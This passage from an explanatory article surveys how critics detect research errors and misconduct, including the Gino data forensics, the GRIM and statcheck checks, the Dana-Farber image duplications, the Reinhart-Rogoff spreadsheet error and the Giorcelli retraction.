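Gino told Harvard that an assistant might have made honest errors while cleaning the 2020 data. She also suggested that someone with access to her survey account had changed the original data after publication, which would make the posted file the genuine one. Simmons (2024) tested this second explanation in *Harvard's Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered*, using the 104 rows where the impurity ratings differed. In the survey account, people who gave worse ratings also wrote more negative words. In the posted file, the relationship was reversed. One participant, for example, had written that the event felt "dirty" but rated it as not dirty at all. If the second explanation were right,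 an intruder would have had to replace nonsensical answers with sensible ones.

She also suggested that a co-author of the 2012 paper had manipulated data. The co-author told The Harvard Crimson that the claims had no basis in reality.

### A second file from 2010

The firm's comparison is valid only if the assistant's file was the true original for the 2012 study. On October 1, 2023, Gino wrote on her website that Harvard had used the wrong dataset and that she had found the right one, which matched the published results. Harvard says she fabricated the dataset she presented.

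In the July post *Metadata Falsificada*, Simonsohn (2026) goes through the report of Julian Ackert, a forensic analyst Harvard hired. Harvard had copied Gino's work laptop in 2021 and again in 2024. Only the 2024 copy contained the file. The 2021 copy had a file with the same name in the same folder, but its contents were different.

Excel had recorded that the new file was last saved on September 23, 2023, but the Mac's catalogue dated it July 17, 2010. Simonsohn explains that saving a file updates both dates while copying it updates only the Mac's, so the Mac's date can't be earlier than Excel's. Ackert concluded that someone had backdated the file by hand. According to the laptop's activity log, a user plugged in a USB drive on the evening of September 23, 2023, and 18 seconds later copied the file over the existing one.

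Ackert also reconstructed the weekend when the study ended. The assistant e-mailed the data to Gino on a Friday afternoon in July 2010, and Gino saved the file on Saturday at 6:43 p.m. By 4:30 p.m. on Sunday she had sent her co-authors results from a version with many changed values and 101 participants instead of 98. Nine days later the assistant happened to send the same data again, still without the anomalies. Simonsohn argues that nobody but Gino had time to make the changes.

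Gino has sworn that neither she nor anyone acting for her created a backdated file or overwrote data to destroy evidence. She says the file is genuine and that she found it in the summer of 2023 among materials from her former office. The dates are hard to reconcile with her account, but Ackert was working for her opponent, she had sued Simonsohn, and no court has yet ruled on the file.

### The lawsuit

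In August 2023 Gino sued Harvard, Datar and the three bloggers for $25 million. She alleged that they had defamed and conspired against her, and that Harvard had discriminated against her as a woman and broken its contract with her. She also claimed that Datar had made a secret deal with the bloggers to delay their posts while Harvard investigated under a policy written for her case.

The bloggers' main defence was that they had published their data and reasoning. Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn (2024), in *Our (First?) Day In Court*, explain that the law treats an inference from disclosed facts as opinion, which cannot be defamatory. In September 2024 Judge Myong Joun dismissed the defamation claims against both Harvard and the bloggers. He ruled that Gino was a public figure, so she had to prove that her critics knew their statements were false or recklessly disregarded the truth. He found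 that she had not plausibly alleged either. He let the contract claim against Harvard continue.

Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in May 2025. According to *Francesca Gino Tells Court Harvard 'Tries To Completely Sidestep' The Central Question* (Ethier, 2026), it had not revoked anyone's tenure since it formalised its tenure rules eight decades earlier. The bloggers asked Joun to make Gino and her former lawyers pay the bloggers' legal costs. *Francesca Gino Wins A Round In Her Continuing Courtroom Drama* (Byrne, 2025) reports that he refused that July because, although he had found her claims weak, the bloggers had not shown that she sued in bad faith. In August Harvard countersued her for defamation over the disputed file.

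Gino's remaining case was mostly about procedure. Her lawyers argued that Harvard waited months to tell her about the investigation, made her prove her innocence, and limited her to two advisers, which kept her from hiring a data expert. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, has made a podcast series arguing that she is innocent.

A jury was due to hear the case on December 7, 2026, but on November 2 Joun ruled for Harvard on all eight remaining claims. *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial* (Chavez, 2026) reports his view that Harvard's decision had "a substantial contemporaneous evidentiary basis". He found only hearsay to support the alleged secret deal. He wrote that the timing of the new misconduct policy deserved scrutiny but did not prove that Harvard had aimed it at Gino. He stressed that he was not deciding whether she had committed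 misconduct.

Later that month Gino asked him to reconsider the contract claim. One of her objections, described in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling* (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026), was that Harvard generally investigates only allegations less than six years old, and three of the four papers were older. Harvard had included them because she had cited them more recently. The court has not yet entered a final judgment. Harvard's countersuit and its request for sanctions over evidence it says she destroyed are still pending.

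### Checks that need only the paper

The bloggers needed a data file, but other forensic checks use only the numbers printed in an article, so a critic can apply them to thousands of articles.

The test of averages described earlier is called GRIM. Suppose 28 people each give a whole-number answer and the paper reports a mean of 3.48. The answers would have to add up to $28 \times 3.48 = 97.44$, but whole numbers can't. The nearest totals are 97 and 98:

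$$\frac{97}{28} \approx 3.46 \qquad\qquad \frac{98}{28} = 3.50$$

No set of 28 answers has a mean of 3.48. The test stops detecting errors at about 100 answers, because every two-decimal number then matches a possible mean after rounding. An average over several questions reaches that limit with fewer people, since 28 people who answer four questions each give 112 answers.

In *The GRIM Test* (2017), Nick Brown and James Heathers checked the 71 psychology articles they found that suited the test, and 36 had at least one impossible mean. They asked for the data behind 21 articles, received nine datasets, and found at least one real reporting error in each. A correct mean can still look impossible if some participants skipped questions.

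The program statcheck recalculates p-values. If a paper reports t(28) = 2.20 and p = .01, statcheck calculates that p should be about .036 and flags the result. *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology* (Nuijten et al., 2016) used it to check more than 250,000 p-values from eight journals. Half of the articles with p-values it could check had at least one that didn't match the reported test result, and one in eight had an error that might have changed whether a result counted as significant. Statcheck can wrongly flag p-values that were legitimately adjusted, for instance to account for running many tests. In 2016 one of its developers posted automatic reports on about 50,000 papers to a public comment site, and the German psychological society objected.

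John Carlisle, a British anaesthetist, devised a check for clinical trials. Most trial reports begin with a table comparing the groups of patients by age, weight and so on before treatment. If researchers assigned patients at random, the groups should differ by about as much as chance would produce. Fabricated groups may be too similar or too different. Carlisle (2017) calculated a p-value for the baseline table of each of 5,087 trials. By chance, 10% should have fallen within 0.05 of either 0 or 1. Instead, 15.2% of the unretracted trials did, as did 43% of the 72 retracted trials.

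Carlisle's method assumes that baseline measurements are unrelated, but some are related, such as height and weight. It also goes wrong when a paper mislabels its measure of spread, which can make ordinary differences look impossible. Even when the method correctly flags a problem, the cause may not be fraud. PREDIMED, a large Spanish trial of the Mediterranean diet, was one of the flagged trials. Its researchers discovered that one site had assigned whole clinics to a diet instead of individual patients, and that other sites had put members of the same household in the same group. The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted the paper in 2018 and published a corrected analysis.

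### What these methods miss

If someone alters a data file before analysing it, the means and p-values computed from it will be consistent with one another. GRIM and statcheck would therefore not detect the kind of tampering that the firm Harvard hired described. The clues were in the posted data files, and most authors don't post theirs. The file for the 2012 paper became public only after eight years.

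Even when critics have the data, they mostly catch careless work. The same 2012 paper contained a field experiment on car insurance, supervised by Dan Ariely of Duke University. Data Colada had shown in 2021 that the experiment's data were fabricated. The annual mileages were spread evenly from zero to 50,000 and then stopped, which doesn't happen with real drivers. Ariely has denied fabricating the data, and the bloggers say they don't know for sure who did. In September 2026 Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) noted that a journal had retracted another Ariely study after sleuths found signs of tampering. The study was probably an influential 2002 paper on procrastination and deadlines, the subject of two posts in Data Colada's *Fake data* archive.

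A more competent fabricator would draw the mileages from a realistic distribution and not leave rows out of order. She could also type invented answers into the survey platform. The original and published files would then match, and even an investigator with full access might find no discrepancy.

The strongest evidence against Gino came from comparing two versions of a file, which outsiders can rarely do without help from someone inside the project. Another such comparison followed in November 2026. Adam Grant, who had written a 2011 paper on leadership with Gino and David Hofmann, gave Data Colada both Gino's data file and an earlier one from a research assistant. The main experiment measured how many T-shirts people folded. In *Data Falsificada #5*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2026) found that the count was the same in both files for 130 of 159 participants and different for the other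 29. They present the differences as evidence of fraud. The assistant had warned that the earlier file might contain a few values that someone later corrected. Gino maintains that she has never committed academic misconduct.

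## Sholto David and the Dana-Farber cancer images

Data Colada needed data files to make its case, but much of the evidence in biomedicine is photographs that journals publish for anyone to inspect. In *Dana-Farberications at Harvard University*, David (2024) challenged dozens of papers from the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, a Harvard-affiliated research hospital in Boston, by pointing to images of blots, cells and mice that seemed to appear more than once under different labels. Several of the institute's leaders, including its president, Laurie Glimcher, had co-written papers he challenged.

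WilmerHale's *Recent False Claims Act Settlement Highlights the Importance of Vetting Federal Grant* (2025), a law firm's note on the case, describes Sholto David as a molecular biologist at a biotech firm in Wales who has commented on thousands of papers. Retraction Watch's *Dana-Farber settles suit alleging image manipulation for $15 million* reports that he had been writing about a researcher at another cancer centre and reached Dana-Farber by following chains of co-authors. In his post of January 2, 2024, he credits commenters on PubPeer, a website for discussing published papers, who had already been flagging the work of two senior Dana-Farber researchers for ten years.

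David's tone was mocking, and he called much of the research "hopelessly corrupt with errors". The institute still reacted quickly, and by January 22 it was asking journals to retract six papers and, according to the WSJ's *Dana-Farber Cancer Institute to Pay $15 Million to Settle Fraud Allegations*, to correct 31 others. Its research integrity officer, Barrett Rollins, told *Science* that a discrepancy in an image is not evidence of intent to deceive, and that such errors are often unintentional. Rollins had co-authored two of the papers and stepped aside from the inquiries into those. When David had earlier asked Glimcher about duplicated plots in one of her papers, she referred him to a co-author's laboratory.

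### Bands on a blot

Many of the disputed images are *western blots*, which show whether a sample contains a particular protein and roughly how much. A researcher puts each sample in its own lane at the top of a gel, and an electric current pulls the proteins downwards, the smallest ones fastest. She transfers them to a membrane and adds an antibody that sticks to the target protein. After a further chemical step, a dark band appears in each lane that contains the protein. A faint band might only mean that she put less material in that lane, so she also tests for a protein that all the samples should contain in similar amounts, often beta-actin. This second row of bands is the *loading control*.

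The ragged edges, smears, specks and background grain of a blot are largely accidental, and two separate experiments will not produce the same ones. A shared general shape means little, because many bands look alike, but two bands that also share every notch and speck almost certainly come from the same photograph. This is why David asked readers to look at the edges of the bands in one Dana-Farber figure.

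Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist, used this method on a much larger scale. For *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications* (Bik, Casadevall and Fang, 2016), she looked through the images in 20,621 papers, spending about a minute on each paper. When something looked familiar, she adjusted the colours in an ordinary image viewer to bring out the details. Her two co-authors then examined each suspicious figure, and the team counted a paper only if all three agreed, which they did for about 90% of her selections.

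Nobody can remember the images in a million other papers, so software is much better at finding pictures that authors have reused from one paper to the next. Imagetwin, one of the main programs, compares the figures in a paper with one another and with a database of about 75 million scientific images. A person then has to judge whether the match is real. Staff at the American Society for Microbiology, which publishes 15 journals, put one image on top of the other in Photoshop and subtract them. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the brightness values of the two images at point $i$, the result at that point is

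$$d_i = |a_i - b_i|.$$

Identical images give zero everywhere, so the screen goes black. Two different bands of similar shape leave a visible pattern because their edges and grain don't cancel out. If the copy is upside down or a different size, the checker has to undo that first.

The software misses duplications too. In *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies*, Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues (2025) found some duplications only by eye. They also report that Imagetwin may find nothing in the PDF of a whole article but detect a duplication in a high-resolution copy of one of its figures, or the reverse.

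### Which duplications can be innocent

Bik and her co-authors sorted the 782 papers they flagged into three classes. A paper with several problems went into the most serious class that applied.

| Class | What the reader sees | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple duplication | The same picture appears twice, under labels for different experiments | 230 (29%) |
| Duplication with repositioning | Two pictures overlap, but one is shifted, rotated or reversed | 356 (46%) |
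| Duplication with alteration | Bands, lanes or cells appear more than once within a picture, or a patch covers part of it | 196 (25%) |

They thought simple duplications, such as the same file inserted twice, were the most likely to be honest errors. The other two kinds usually take deliberate effort, so the team considered them "somewhat more likely" to result from misconduct. The cautious wording is justified because a researcher can photograph overlapping parts of one microscope slide, mislabel the files and publish a repositioned image without editing anything. Three copies of one band on a single blot are harder to explain innocently.

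Several figures from the same experiment can legitimately share a loading control, so Bik and colleagues did not count those cases. They also ignored patches on empty background and visible cuts between lanes. Many journals now discourage both, but they don't necessarily misrepresent the data.

*ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* (Chaturvedi, Hibbard and colleagues, 2025) lists the explanations authors gave the microbiology society for duplicated images. Most often, they said they had forgotten to replace a placeholder image or had intentionally used one control for a large experiment. Others said they had mislabelled a folder or made a mistake while assembling the figure. These are the authors' own accounts, although the society asked for original data where necessary.

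A duplicated picture also doesn't prove the finding is false, since the researcher may have done the experiment properly. In six of the society's 12 most difficult cases, editors let the authors replace the images with ones from replicate or newly repeated experiments. In the other six, the authors had no satisfactory explanation or no original data, and the journals withdrew acceptance of the papers.

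### How common duplicated images are

The 782 papers are 3.8% of Bik's sample. The rate was below 2% for papers from before 2003 and about 4% or more in most later years. For 559 of the flagged papers, the team also checked other papers by the same first and last authors, and found duplications in 11.1% of these other papers. Some laboratories evidently have a persistent problem. Either careless filing or dishonesty could explain it.

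Bik's figure is probably too low. She didn't compare images from different papers, and her search was limited to what a person can spot in a minute. Later studies of narrower samples have found higher rates:

- *Analysis and correction of inappropriate image duplication* (2018), another study by Bik's team, found duplications in 6.1% of 960 papers from one biology journal.
- In *A Quantitative Study of Inappropriate Image Duplication in the Journal Toxicology Reports*, David checked 715 papers with relevant images, first by eye and then with Imagetwin. He found duplications in 16%, and the software increased the count.
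- Aquarius and colleagues examined 608 animal studies of brain injury after a type of stroke and judged 40% problematic, nearly all because of their images.

The last figure, 40%, comes from an unusual field. Aquarius's team set out to review possible treatments, and found that hundreds of compounds had supposedly worked in animals although none worked in patients. They dropped the review and investigated the images instead. They also searched for images shared between papers, which Bik could not do, and found them in 133 of the papers. So the 40% doesn't show that duplication has become ten times as common since 2016, and it can't be generalized to biomedicine as a whole.

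The microbiology society reports a much lower rate of 3.9% and concludes that duplication has not increased since Bik's study. The 3.9% is 248 manuscripts out of all 6,416 that its journals accepted, including those that staff didn't run through Imagetwin. Among the 2,627 they did screen, the rate was 9.4%, which is the better comparison with Bik's sample because she also chose papers likely to contain suitable images. The trend remains unclear, though, because the society's staff had better tools than she did.

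### Suing on the government's behalf

In April 2024, David used his findings to sue Dana-Farber under the False Claims Act, which prohibits obtaining federal money through false claims. The Act lets a private person sue on behalf of the United States, in a *qui tam* action, and a judge can award the whistleblower up to 30% of any money the government recovers. The complaint normally stays sealed while the Department of Justice investigates.

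A misleading figure in a journal is not itself a claim for federal money, but a grant can connect it to one. An institution that accepts a grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, certifies that it will follow the grant's terms, and its researchers describe their earlier papers when they apply for further grants. David's complaint therefore listed 95 papers along with several grants that relied on data in some of them. One of his lawyers, Eugenie Reich, told Retraction Watch that most of the evidence had been "in plain sight for a long time" and that David had put it together.

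In December 2025 Dana-Farber agreed to pay $15 million. The Department of Justice's *Dana-Farber Cancer Institute Agrees to Pay $15M to Settle Fraud Allegations* lists what the institute admitted:

- Its researchers used six NIH grants for work that led to 14 publications with "misrepresented and/or duplicated" images and data. Some images represented more than one experimental condition, mouse or point in time. Others had been rotated, magnified or stretched.
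- A supervising researcher did not oversee this work sufficiently, and the institute spent grant money on costs that the rules did not allow.
- Another researcher received four NIH grants after discussing one of his own articles in the applications, without disclosing that some of its images and data were misrepresented or duplicated.

David received $2,625,000, or 17.5% of the settlement. In January 2024 he told the blog's readers that he had one supporter on Patreon, a donation site. More than $8.5 million of the settlement counts as restitution to the government.

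Other research institutions have paid under the same law. Brigham and Women's Hospital settled for $10 million in 2017, according to Retraction Watch's *False claims allegations cost Mass General, former Harvard researcher* (2021). Duke University paid $112.5 million in a case brought by Joseph Thomas, a former lab technician, who received $33.8 million. Thomas had worked at Duke, whereas David built his case from published papers. David's case took 20 months, while a lawyer who specialises in these suits says that most take at least three years.

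In the settlement, Dana-Farber admitted the facts in the list, but the Department of Justice describes the legal claims as "allegations only", and no court has determined liability. The agreement doesn't name the researchers. Retraction Watch found that 12 of the 14 papers have the same senior author, but the admission about the supervisor concerns poor oversight and doesn't establish who duplicated the images or why. Reich herself described the pattern as flawed data and "not fraudulent or misconduct". The admissions cover only a small part of the 95 papers in David's complaint.

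### Ten years of corrections

Dana-Farber asked for retractions within three weeks of David's post, but most authors, institutions and journals move far more slowly. Bik reported most of the 782 papers she had flagged to the journals in 2015. In Retraction Watch's *10 years ago, Elisabeth Bik published a preprint heard around the world* (2026), she counts 177 retractions, 256 corrections and 42 expressions of concern (notices that warn readers of a possible problem). Those add up to 475 papers, or about 60%, and the other 307 had received none of these after more than ten years.

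A correction is often the right outcome. In the 2018 study of one biology journal, editors corrected 41 of the 59 flagged papers and retracted five, and Bik's team concluded that most of the duplications were errors in preparing figures. But the journal declined to act on six papers because the problem was more than six years old, according to Retraction Watch's *35,000 papers may need to be retracted for image doctoring* (2018). The six-year limit came from the rules of the US Office of Research Integrity, and Gino has invoked a similar limit against Harvard. Old files do get lost, and authors may no longer be able to defend themselves, but readers can still see the duplicated image and may still rely on the paper.

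Aquarius's team reported their findings to journals and publishers and on PubPeer. By July 2025, journals had corrected 55 of the 243 papers the team found problematic and retracted 19. Nine of the corrected papers still had an old problem or turned out to have a new one.

Journals can take years to act even after an official finding of misconduct. Eliezer Masliah led the neuroscience division of the National Institute on Aging, part of NIH, from 2016 to 2024. NIH received allegations about his work in May 2023, opened a formal investigation that December and finished it on September 15, 2024. NIH (2024) announced that it had found falsification or fabrication in two papers, in which the same figure panels appeared under labels for different experiments.

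The same day, *Science* published an investigation of a much larger body of work. The Hospitalist reports that the article raised doubts about "scores" of Masliah's studies and drew on a dossier of about 300 pages. According to Alzforum's *Data Fabrication Ousted NIA Neuroscience Director Eliezer Masliah*, the questioned papers date from 1997 to 2023, and he is the only author they all share. One paper apparently presents two crops of the same image of a mouse's hippocampus as if they came from a normal mouse and a genetically altered one.

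Retraction Watch's *Former NIH neuroscientist passes 30 retractions* (2026) reports that Masliah had 32 retractions by November 2026. Fifteen of them came in 2026, more than a year after the NIH finding. He has co-authored over 800 papers, and his work has more than 147,000 citations. The NIH finding covers only two papers. His co-authorship of the rest is a reason to investigate them, but it can't show who altered an image.

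### Screening before publication

Publishers now check many images before a paper appears. In a trial from March 2023 to March 2024, the microbiology society's staff screened accepted manuscripts with Imagetwin and their older tools. They found problems in 410 of the 2,627 manuscripts, including 125 with undisclosed splices and 37 with enhancements to only part of an image. Authors could fix nearly all of the problems. Chaturvedi and colleagues estimate that resolving a problem takes staff an average of 1.5 hours before publication and up to 10 hours afterwards. The society now screens manuscripts when authors submit a revision, so that editors can act before accepting a paper.

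Earlier evidence suggested that screening helps. The *Journal of Cell Biology*, one of the first journals to inspect every accepted figure, had the lowest rate of image duplication in Bik's 2016 study, 0.3%, compared with 12.4% at the worst journal. Careful authors may prefer journals that screen, but the gap is large.

In 2026 the checks spread to journals' submission systems. In April Silverchair (2026) announced that it was adding Imagetwin to ScholarOne, which many journals use. *Proofig AI Joins the Silverchair Universe* (Hansen, 2026) reports that Silverchair added a competing program in November. Also in November, Elsevier, a large publisher, announced in *Elsevier enhances research integrity capabilities with Clear Skies acquisition* that it was expanding its own screening and had bought a company that detects research misconduct.

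These systems can stop a bad figure, but on their own they don't check the millions of papers already in print. Sleuths use the same software on those. Retraction Watch's *'Electrophoresis porn'* (2026) describes a 2019 study of diabetic rats whose blots also appeared in 23 unrelated papers, on subjects including breast cancer and osteoporosis. The journal retracted the rat study in 2026. Such a match shows that at least some of the papers misuse the image, but not which group, if any, made the original.

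Screening also gives a dishonest author a chance to replace a suspicious image with a better fake. For Better Science's *How AI will end science fraud* (2026) argues that some AI tools can now generate convincing research data from nothing, while others can detect ever smaller duplications. A newly generated blot need not match any earlier image, so a search for copies would miss it. Imagetwin's version for ScholarOne also looks for AI-generated figures, but in 2025 Chaturvedi and colleagues considered such detectors not yet reliable.

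## Two challenged economics papers: a spreadsheet error and a retraction

Data Colada and Sholto David could show that something was wrong with a data file or a figure, but usually not how it had happened. In 2013, a graduate student and two colleagues overturned the most striking number in "Growth in a Time of Debt", an influential 2010 paper on government debt by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff. They did it by checking the arithmetic, and didn't need to know how the errors had happened. A more recent dispute, over a 2019 paper by Michela Giorcelli of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), concerns documents from the 1950s, and the critic could not settle it alone.

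### A spreadsheet sent on request

Reinhart and Rogoff sorted each year of data for 20 advanced economies, from 1946 to 2009, into one of four groups by government debt relative to GDP (the value of everything a country produces in a year). Growth averaged 4.1% a year in the group with the least debt and 2.8% in each of the next two. In the group with debt above 90% of GDP, it averaged −0.1%.

The apparent sharp drop in growth once debt passed 90% of GDP appealed to politicians who wanted to cut deficits after the 2007–09 financial crisis. In a budget plan that the US House of Representatives passed, Republican congressman Paul Ryan cited the paper as his only evidence on how high debt affects growth. George Osborne, then Britain's finance minister, often cited it too.

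Thomas Herndon, a doctoral student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst according to Truthout's *Does High Public Debt Stifle Economic Growth*, tried to reproduce the averages with economists Michael Ash and Robert Pollin. Reinhart and Rogoff had posted each country's historical data on their website but hadn't explained exactly which series, years and methods they used, and the three critics couldn't reproduce the published numbers. At that point, the mistake could have been their own. They asked for the working spreadsheet, which Reinhart and Rogoff sent on April 4, 2013. Eleven days later, in *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?*, Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013) put average growth in the most indebted group at 2.2%.

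### How −0.1% became 2.2%

One fault was a formula that averaged rows 30 to 44 of the spreadsheet instead of rows 30 to 49. Each row held one country, so the formula left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Austria and Denmark never had debt above 90% of GDP, so omitting them did not affect the highest-debt group, but Belgium had 25 years above that level.

Reinhart and Rogoff had also left out the first postwar years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, without mentioning it in the paper. All 14 missing country-years (one country in one year) belonged in the top group. New Zealand's growth in its four missing years was 7.7%, 11.9%, −9.9% and 10.8%. In 1951, its only year left in the group, growth was −7.6%. They kept the United States for 1946 to 1949, although its economy shrank in three of those years as the country demobilised. Together, the short formula and the missing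 years reduced the top group from 110 country-years to 71.

The remaining fault, in the critics' view, was the weighting. Reinhart and Rogoff averaged each country's years first and then averaged the countries, so a country counted the same however long it had been in the group. Britain spent 19 years there and grew by an average of 2.4% a year. New Zealand contributed one bad year. For these two countries alone, the two ways of averaging give

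$$\frac{2.4+(-7.6)}{2}=-2.6 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{19\times 2.4+1\times(-7.6)}{20}=1.9.$$

On the left each country counts once, and on the right each year does.

Seven countries remained in the top group. Someone had also mistyped New Zealand's figure as −7.9. With Greece, Ireland, Italy, Japan, Britain, the United States and New Zealand in that order, the published average comes out as

$$\frac{2.9+2.4+1.0+0.7+2.4-2.0-7.9}{7}=\frac{-0.5}{7}\approx -0.1.$$

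Without New Zealand, the other six average 1.2%.

Herndon and colleagues later published a fuller version in the *Cambridge Journal of Economics*, with the effect of every combination of faults:

| Faults included | Average growth with debt above 90% |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| Short formula only | 1.9% |
| Missing years only | 1.9% |
| Equal weight for each country only | 1.9% |
| Short formula and missing years | 1.7% |
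| Short formula and equal weights | 1.4% |
| Missing years and equal weights | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |
| All three and the typing slip | −0.1% |

The short formula is the easiest fault to explain, but correcting it alone would have raised the average only to about 0.3%, still far below the other groups. Most of the error came from the missing years and the equal weights together. The missing years left New Zealand with a single terrible year, and the equal weights gave that year a seventh of the weight in the average.

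Equal weighting can also be defended, unlike the short formula. Growth in one year resembles growth in the next, so 19 years of British data don't contain 19 times as much information as one year from New Zealand. Herndon and colleagues accept this, but object that Reinhart and Rogoff never explained or justified their choice. On the complete data, the choice barely affects the results.

### What Reinhart and Rogoff conceded

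Reinhart and Rogoff replied in two long *New York Times* articles and an errata memorandum. They acknowledged that the formula's range was too short but defended their weighting, writing, "It is the accusation that our weighting procedure is unconventional that is itself unconventional." They also denied picking years to suit their conclusion, and said that their debt data still had gaps when they wrote the paper.

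Part of Reinhart and Rogoff's claim survives the corrections. Herndon and colleagues found that countries with debt above 90% of GDP grew by 2.2% a year, compared with 3.2% for the next lower debt group. That gap of one percentage point is about what Reinhart and Rogoff had reported for median growth. But the sharp drop at 90% disappears. When Herndon and colleagues split the top group, growth was 2.4% for debt between 90% and 120% of GDP and 1.6% above that. In a longer dataset starting in 1790, Reinhart and Rogoff had found that growth halved at the 90% line, from 3.4% to 1.7%, but the corrected fall is from 2.5% to 2.1%.

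Neither set of averages can show that debt slows growth. A recession cuts tax revenue and raises public spending, so slow growth also produces debt, as Reinhart and Rogoff acknowledged in other work. The pattern also changes over time, and between 2000 and 2009 the most indebted countries grew slightly faster than the next most indebted group.

The dispute continued after the concession. In January 2014, Pollin defended the reanalysis against its critics in *Response to Charges Concerning the Herndon/Ash/Pollin Replication* (Pollin, 2014).

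### An Italian programme and its documents

In *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers*, Giorcelli (2019) studied a 1950s programme in which the United States trained Italian managers at American firms and provided Italian companies with advanced machines. She compared the participating firms with those that an unexpected budget cut had excluded. She reported that firms that sent managers performed better for at least 15 years, while the gains from new machines levelled off. The paper appeared in the *American Economic Review*, one of the leading economics journals, and other researchers cited it hundreds of times.

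Giorcelli had posted a replication package. A critic could rerun it to check her calculations, but would need the historical records to check whether the firms in the data had really taken part in the programme. Davide Cantoni, an economic historian at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, looked at those records, and the journal started investigating in early 2025 after he raised the matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal’s investigation into paper finds modern text in images* (2026).

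Cantoni (2026) wrote a comment on the paper under the same title, *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers*. He could not locate the archival records on the participating firms and people. Giorcelli had written that the programme was limited to five provinces and that 1,275 managers could join the study trips. Cantoni concluded from the archives and the existing literature that the programme was substantially smaller, and he saw no sign of a geographic limit. These discrepancies matter because Giorcelli's comparison depends on knowing which firms took part and which the cut excluded.

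Giorcelli responded to his comment with images of documents from the 1950s. Cantoni noticed features of digital typesetting in several of them, and in one the letters matched a computer font. A typewriter strikes a metal letter against an inked ribbon, so two impressions of the same letter differ a little in darkness and outline. Most typewriters also use the same straight mark to open and close a quotation. The images had evenly inked letters and curly quotation marks, which a word processor inserts automatically.

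Crosnoe (2026), in *Economics journal retracts UCLA professor’s article, citing evidence authenticity issues*, describes the journal's retraction notice, dated December 1, 2026. The editor asked Giorcelli about the images, and her answers did not resolve the doubts. The journal then hired an independent font specialist, who examined ten images and concluded that nine contained at least some text from the digital era. The specialist thought it "probable" that someone had replaced some of the text in the tenth. The editor separately looked for the original sources of two images, and neither matched what Giorcelli had provided. The journal retracted the paper because its editor had lost confidence in the results.

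Giorcelli contests the retraction, according to the notice. She did not immediately respond to the *Daily Bruin*, UCLA's student newspaper, for which Crosnoe wrote.

Neither Cantoni's comment nor the published account of the notice establishes who put modern text into the images or whether Giorcelli knew about it. The specialist examined images that Giorcelli supplied years after publication, so the result doesn't by itself show that the firm data in the 2019 paper are false. No institution has announced a finding of misconduct. The editor informed UCLA, which declined to comment on the retraction, saying it needed to protect the integrity of its evaluation process. Like Harvard, UCLA normally investigates only alleged misconduct from the past six years, but makes an exception if the researcher has cited the disputed work more recently.

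### What each critic had to prove

Herndon and his colleagues had to show that a formula stopped five rows early. Anyone with the spreadsheet can check this in a minute, and the corrected average is the same whatever caused the mistake. The five omitted countries come first in the alphabet, so an accident is by far the most likely explanation, as the critics said.

Herndon and colleagues had weaker evidence for how they described the missing years. The spreadsheet shows that Reinhart and Rogoff left those years out, but not why. Herndon and colleagues called the exclusions "selective" and later "deliberate", which encourages readers to think about motive, but their recalculation doesn't depend on either word.

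Cantoni had a much harder task. Records that a researcher can't find in an archive may be lost, uncatalogued or in another building, so a failed search can't prove that they never existed. The typography is stronger evidence because nobody had a modern computer font in the 1950s. But a critic who wants to allege fraud still has to consider innocent explanations. For example, someone might have retyped a faded page, and a researcher might have passed on the copy in good faith. As far as the published accounts show, Giorcelli has not offered this explanation, but an investigator would need the original documents, the image files and the correspondence about them to rule it out.

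The journal's editor could ask Giorcelli questions, pay for an expert and look for originals. A university can usually go further. Simmons and colleagues describe how Harvard, for example, examined a spreadsheet from Gino's own computer.

A journal also has less to prove than a university, because an editor who no longer trusts a result can retract it without deciding who was responsible. Under the US rule on research supported by the Public Health Service, an institution can find misconduct only if it identifies a person who acted at least recklessly.

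### Causes of retraction

Ferric Fang, Grant Steen and Arturo Casadevall, in *Misconduct accounts for the majority of retracted scientific publications* (2012), reviewed 2,047 retracted papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. They attributed 67.4% of the retractions to misconduct, 21.3% to error and the rest to other or unknown causes. They counted publishing the same work twice (14.2%) as misconduct, which the US government's definition does not. Fraud, suspected fraud and plagiarism made up 53% of the retractions.

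Those shares are more than a decade old, and a single investigation can now add a large batch of retractions. Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026) reports that one journal retracted 119 papers in October 2026 alone, amid investigations into suspected paper mills, businesses that sell ready-made papers to researchers. When retractions were rarer, one person could have a similar effect. The encyclopedia article *Retraction in academic publishing* cites a dataset in which the physicist Jan Hendrik Schön accounted for 15 papers, or 56% of all those retracted for fraud in 2002 and 2003. The share of retractions that involve fraud is therefore a poor guide to the share of researchers who commit it.

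Retraction statistics are an even poorer guide to how often researchers make mistakes, since many errors lead only to a correction and many others to nothing. Reinhart and Rogoff acknowledged an error in their paper, but it was not retracted. Journals also differ in how they classify a fix. Retraction Watch's *Journal retracts, republishes paper on Long COVID treatment trial* (2026) describes a trial report that left out the dosing of one drug. *Annals of Internal Medicine* retracted the report and published a new version the same day. Another journal might have printed a correction instead, and the report would not have counted as a retraction.

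Sometimes even a paper's authors can't be certain which category its failure belongs in. The Review of Economic Studies retracted *Growing up in a Recession*, a 2014 paper by Paola Giuliano and Antonio Spilimbergo, with the authors' agreement. A new analysis of very similar data did not support the original results, and the retraction notice gives an inadvertent coding error as the likely cause. The original code and data no longer exist, so nobody can point to a faulty line the way Herndon could.

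### When nobody alleges misconduct

Broken machine learning defenses nearly always resemble the spreadsheet error more than the retraction. The designers can run the attack themselves, so the attackers don't need to discuss anyone's honesty. Nearly all the designers who heard from Tramèr's team accepted the result.

Two economics disputes suggest that critics and authors may struggle to discuss errors calmly even when nobody alleges fraud.

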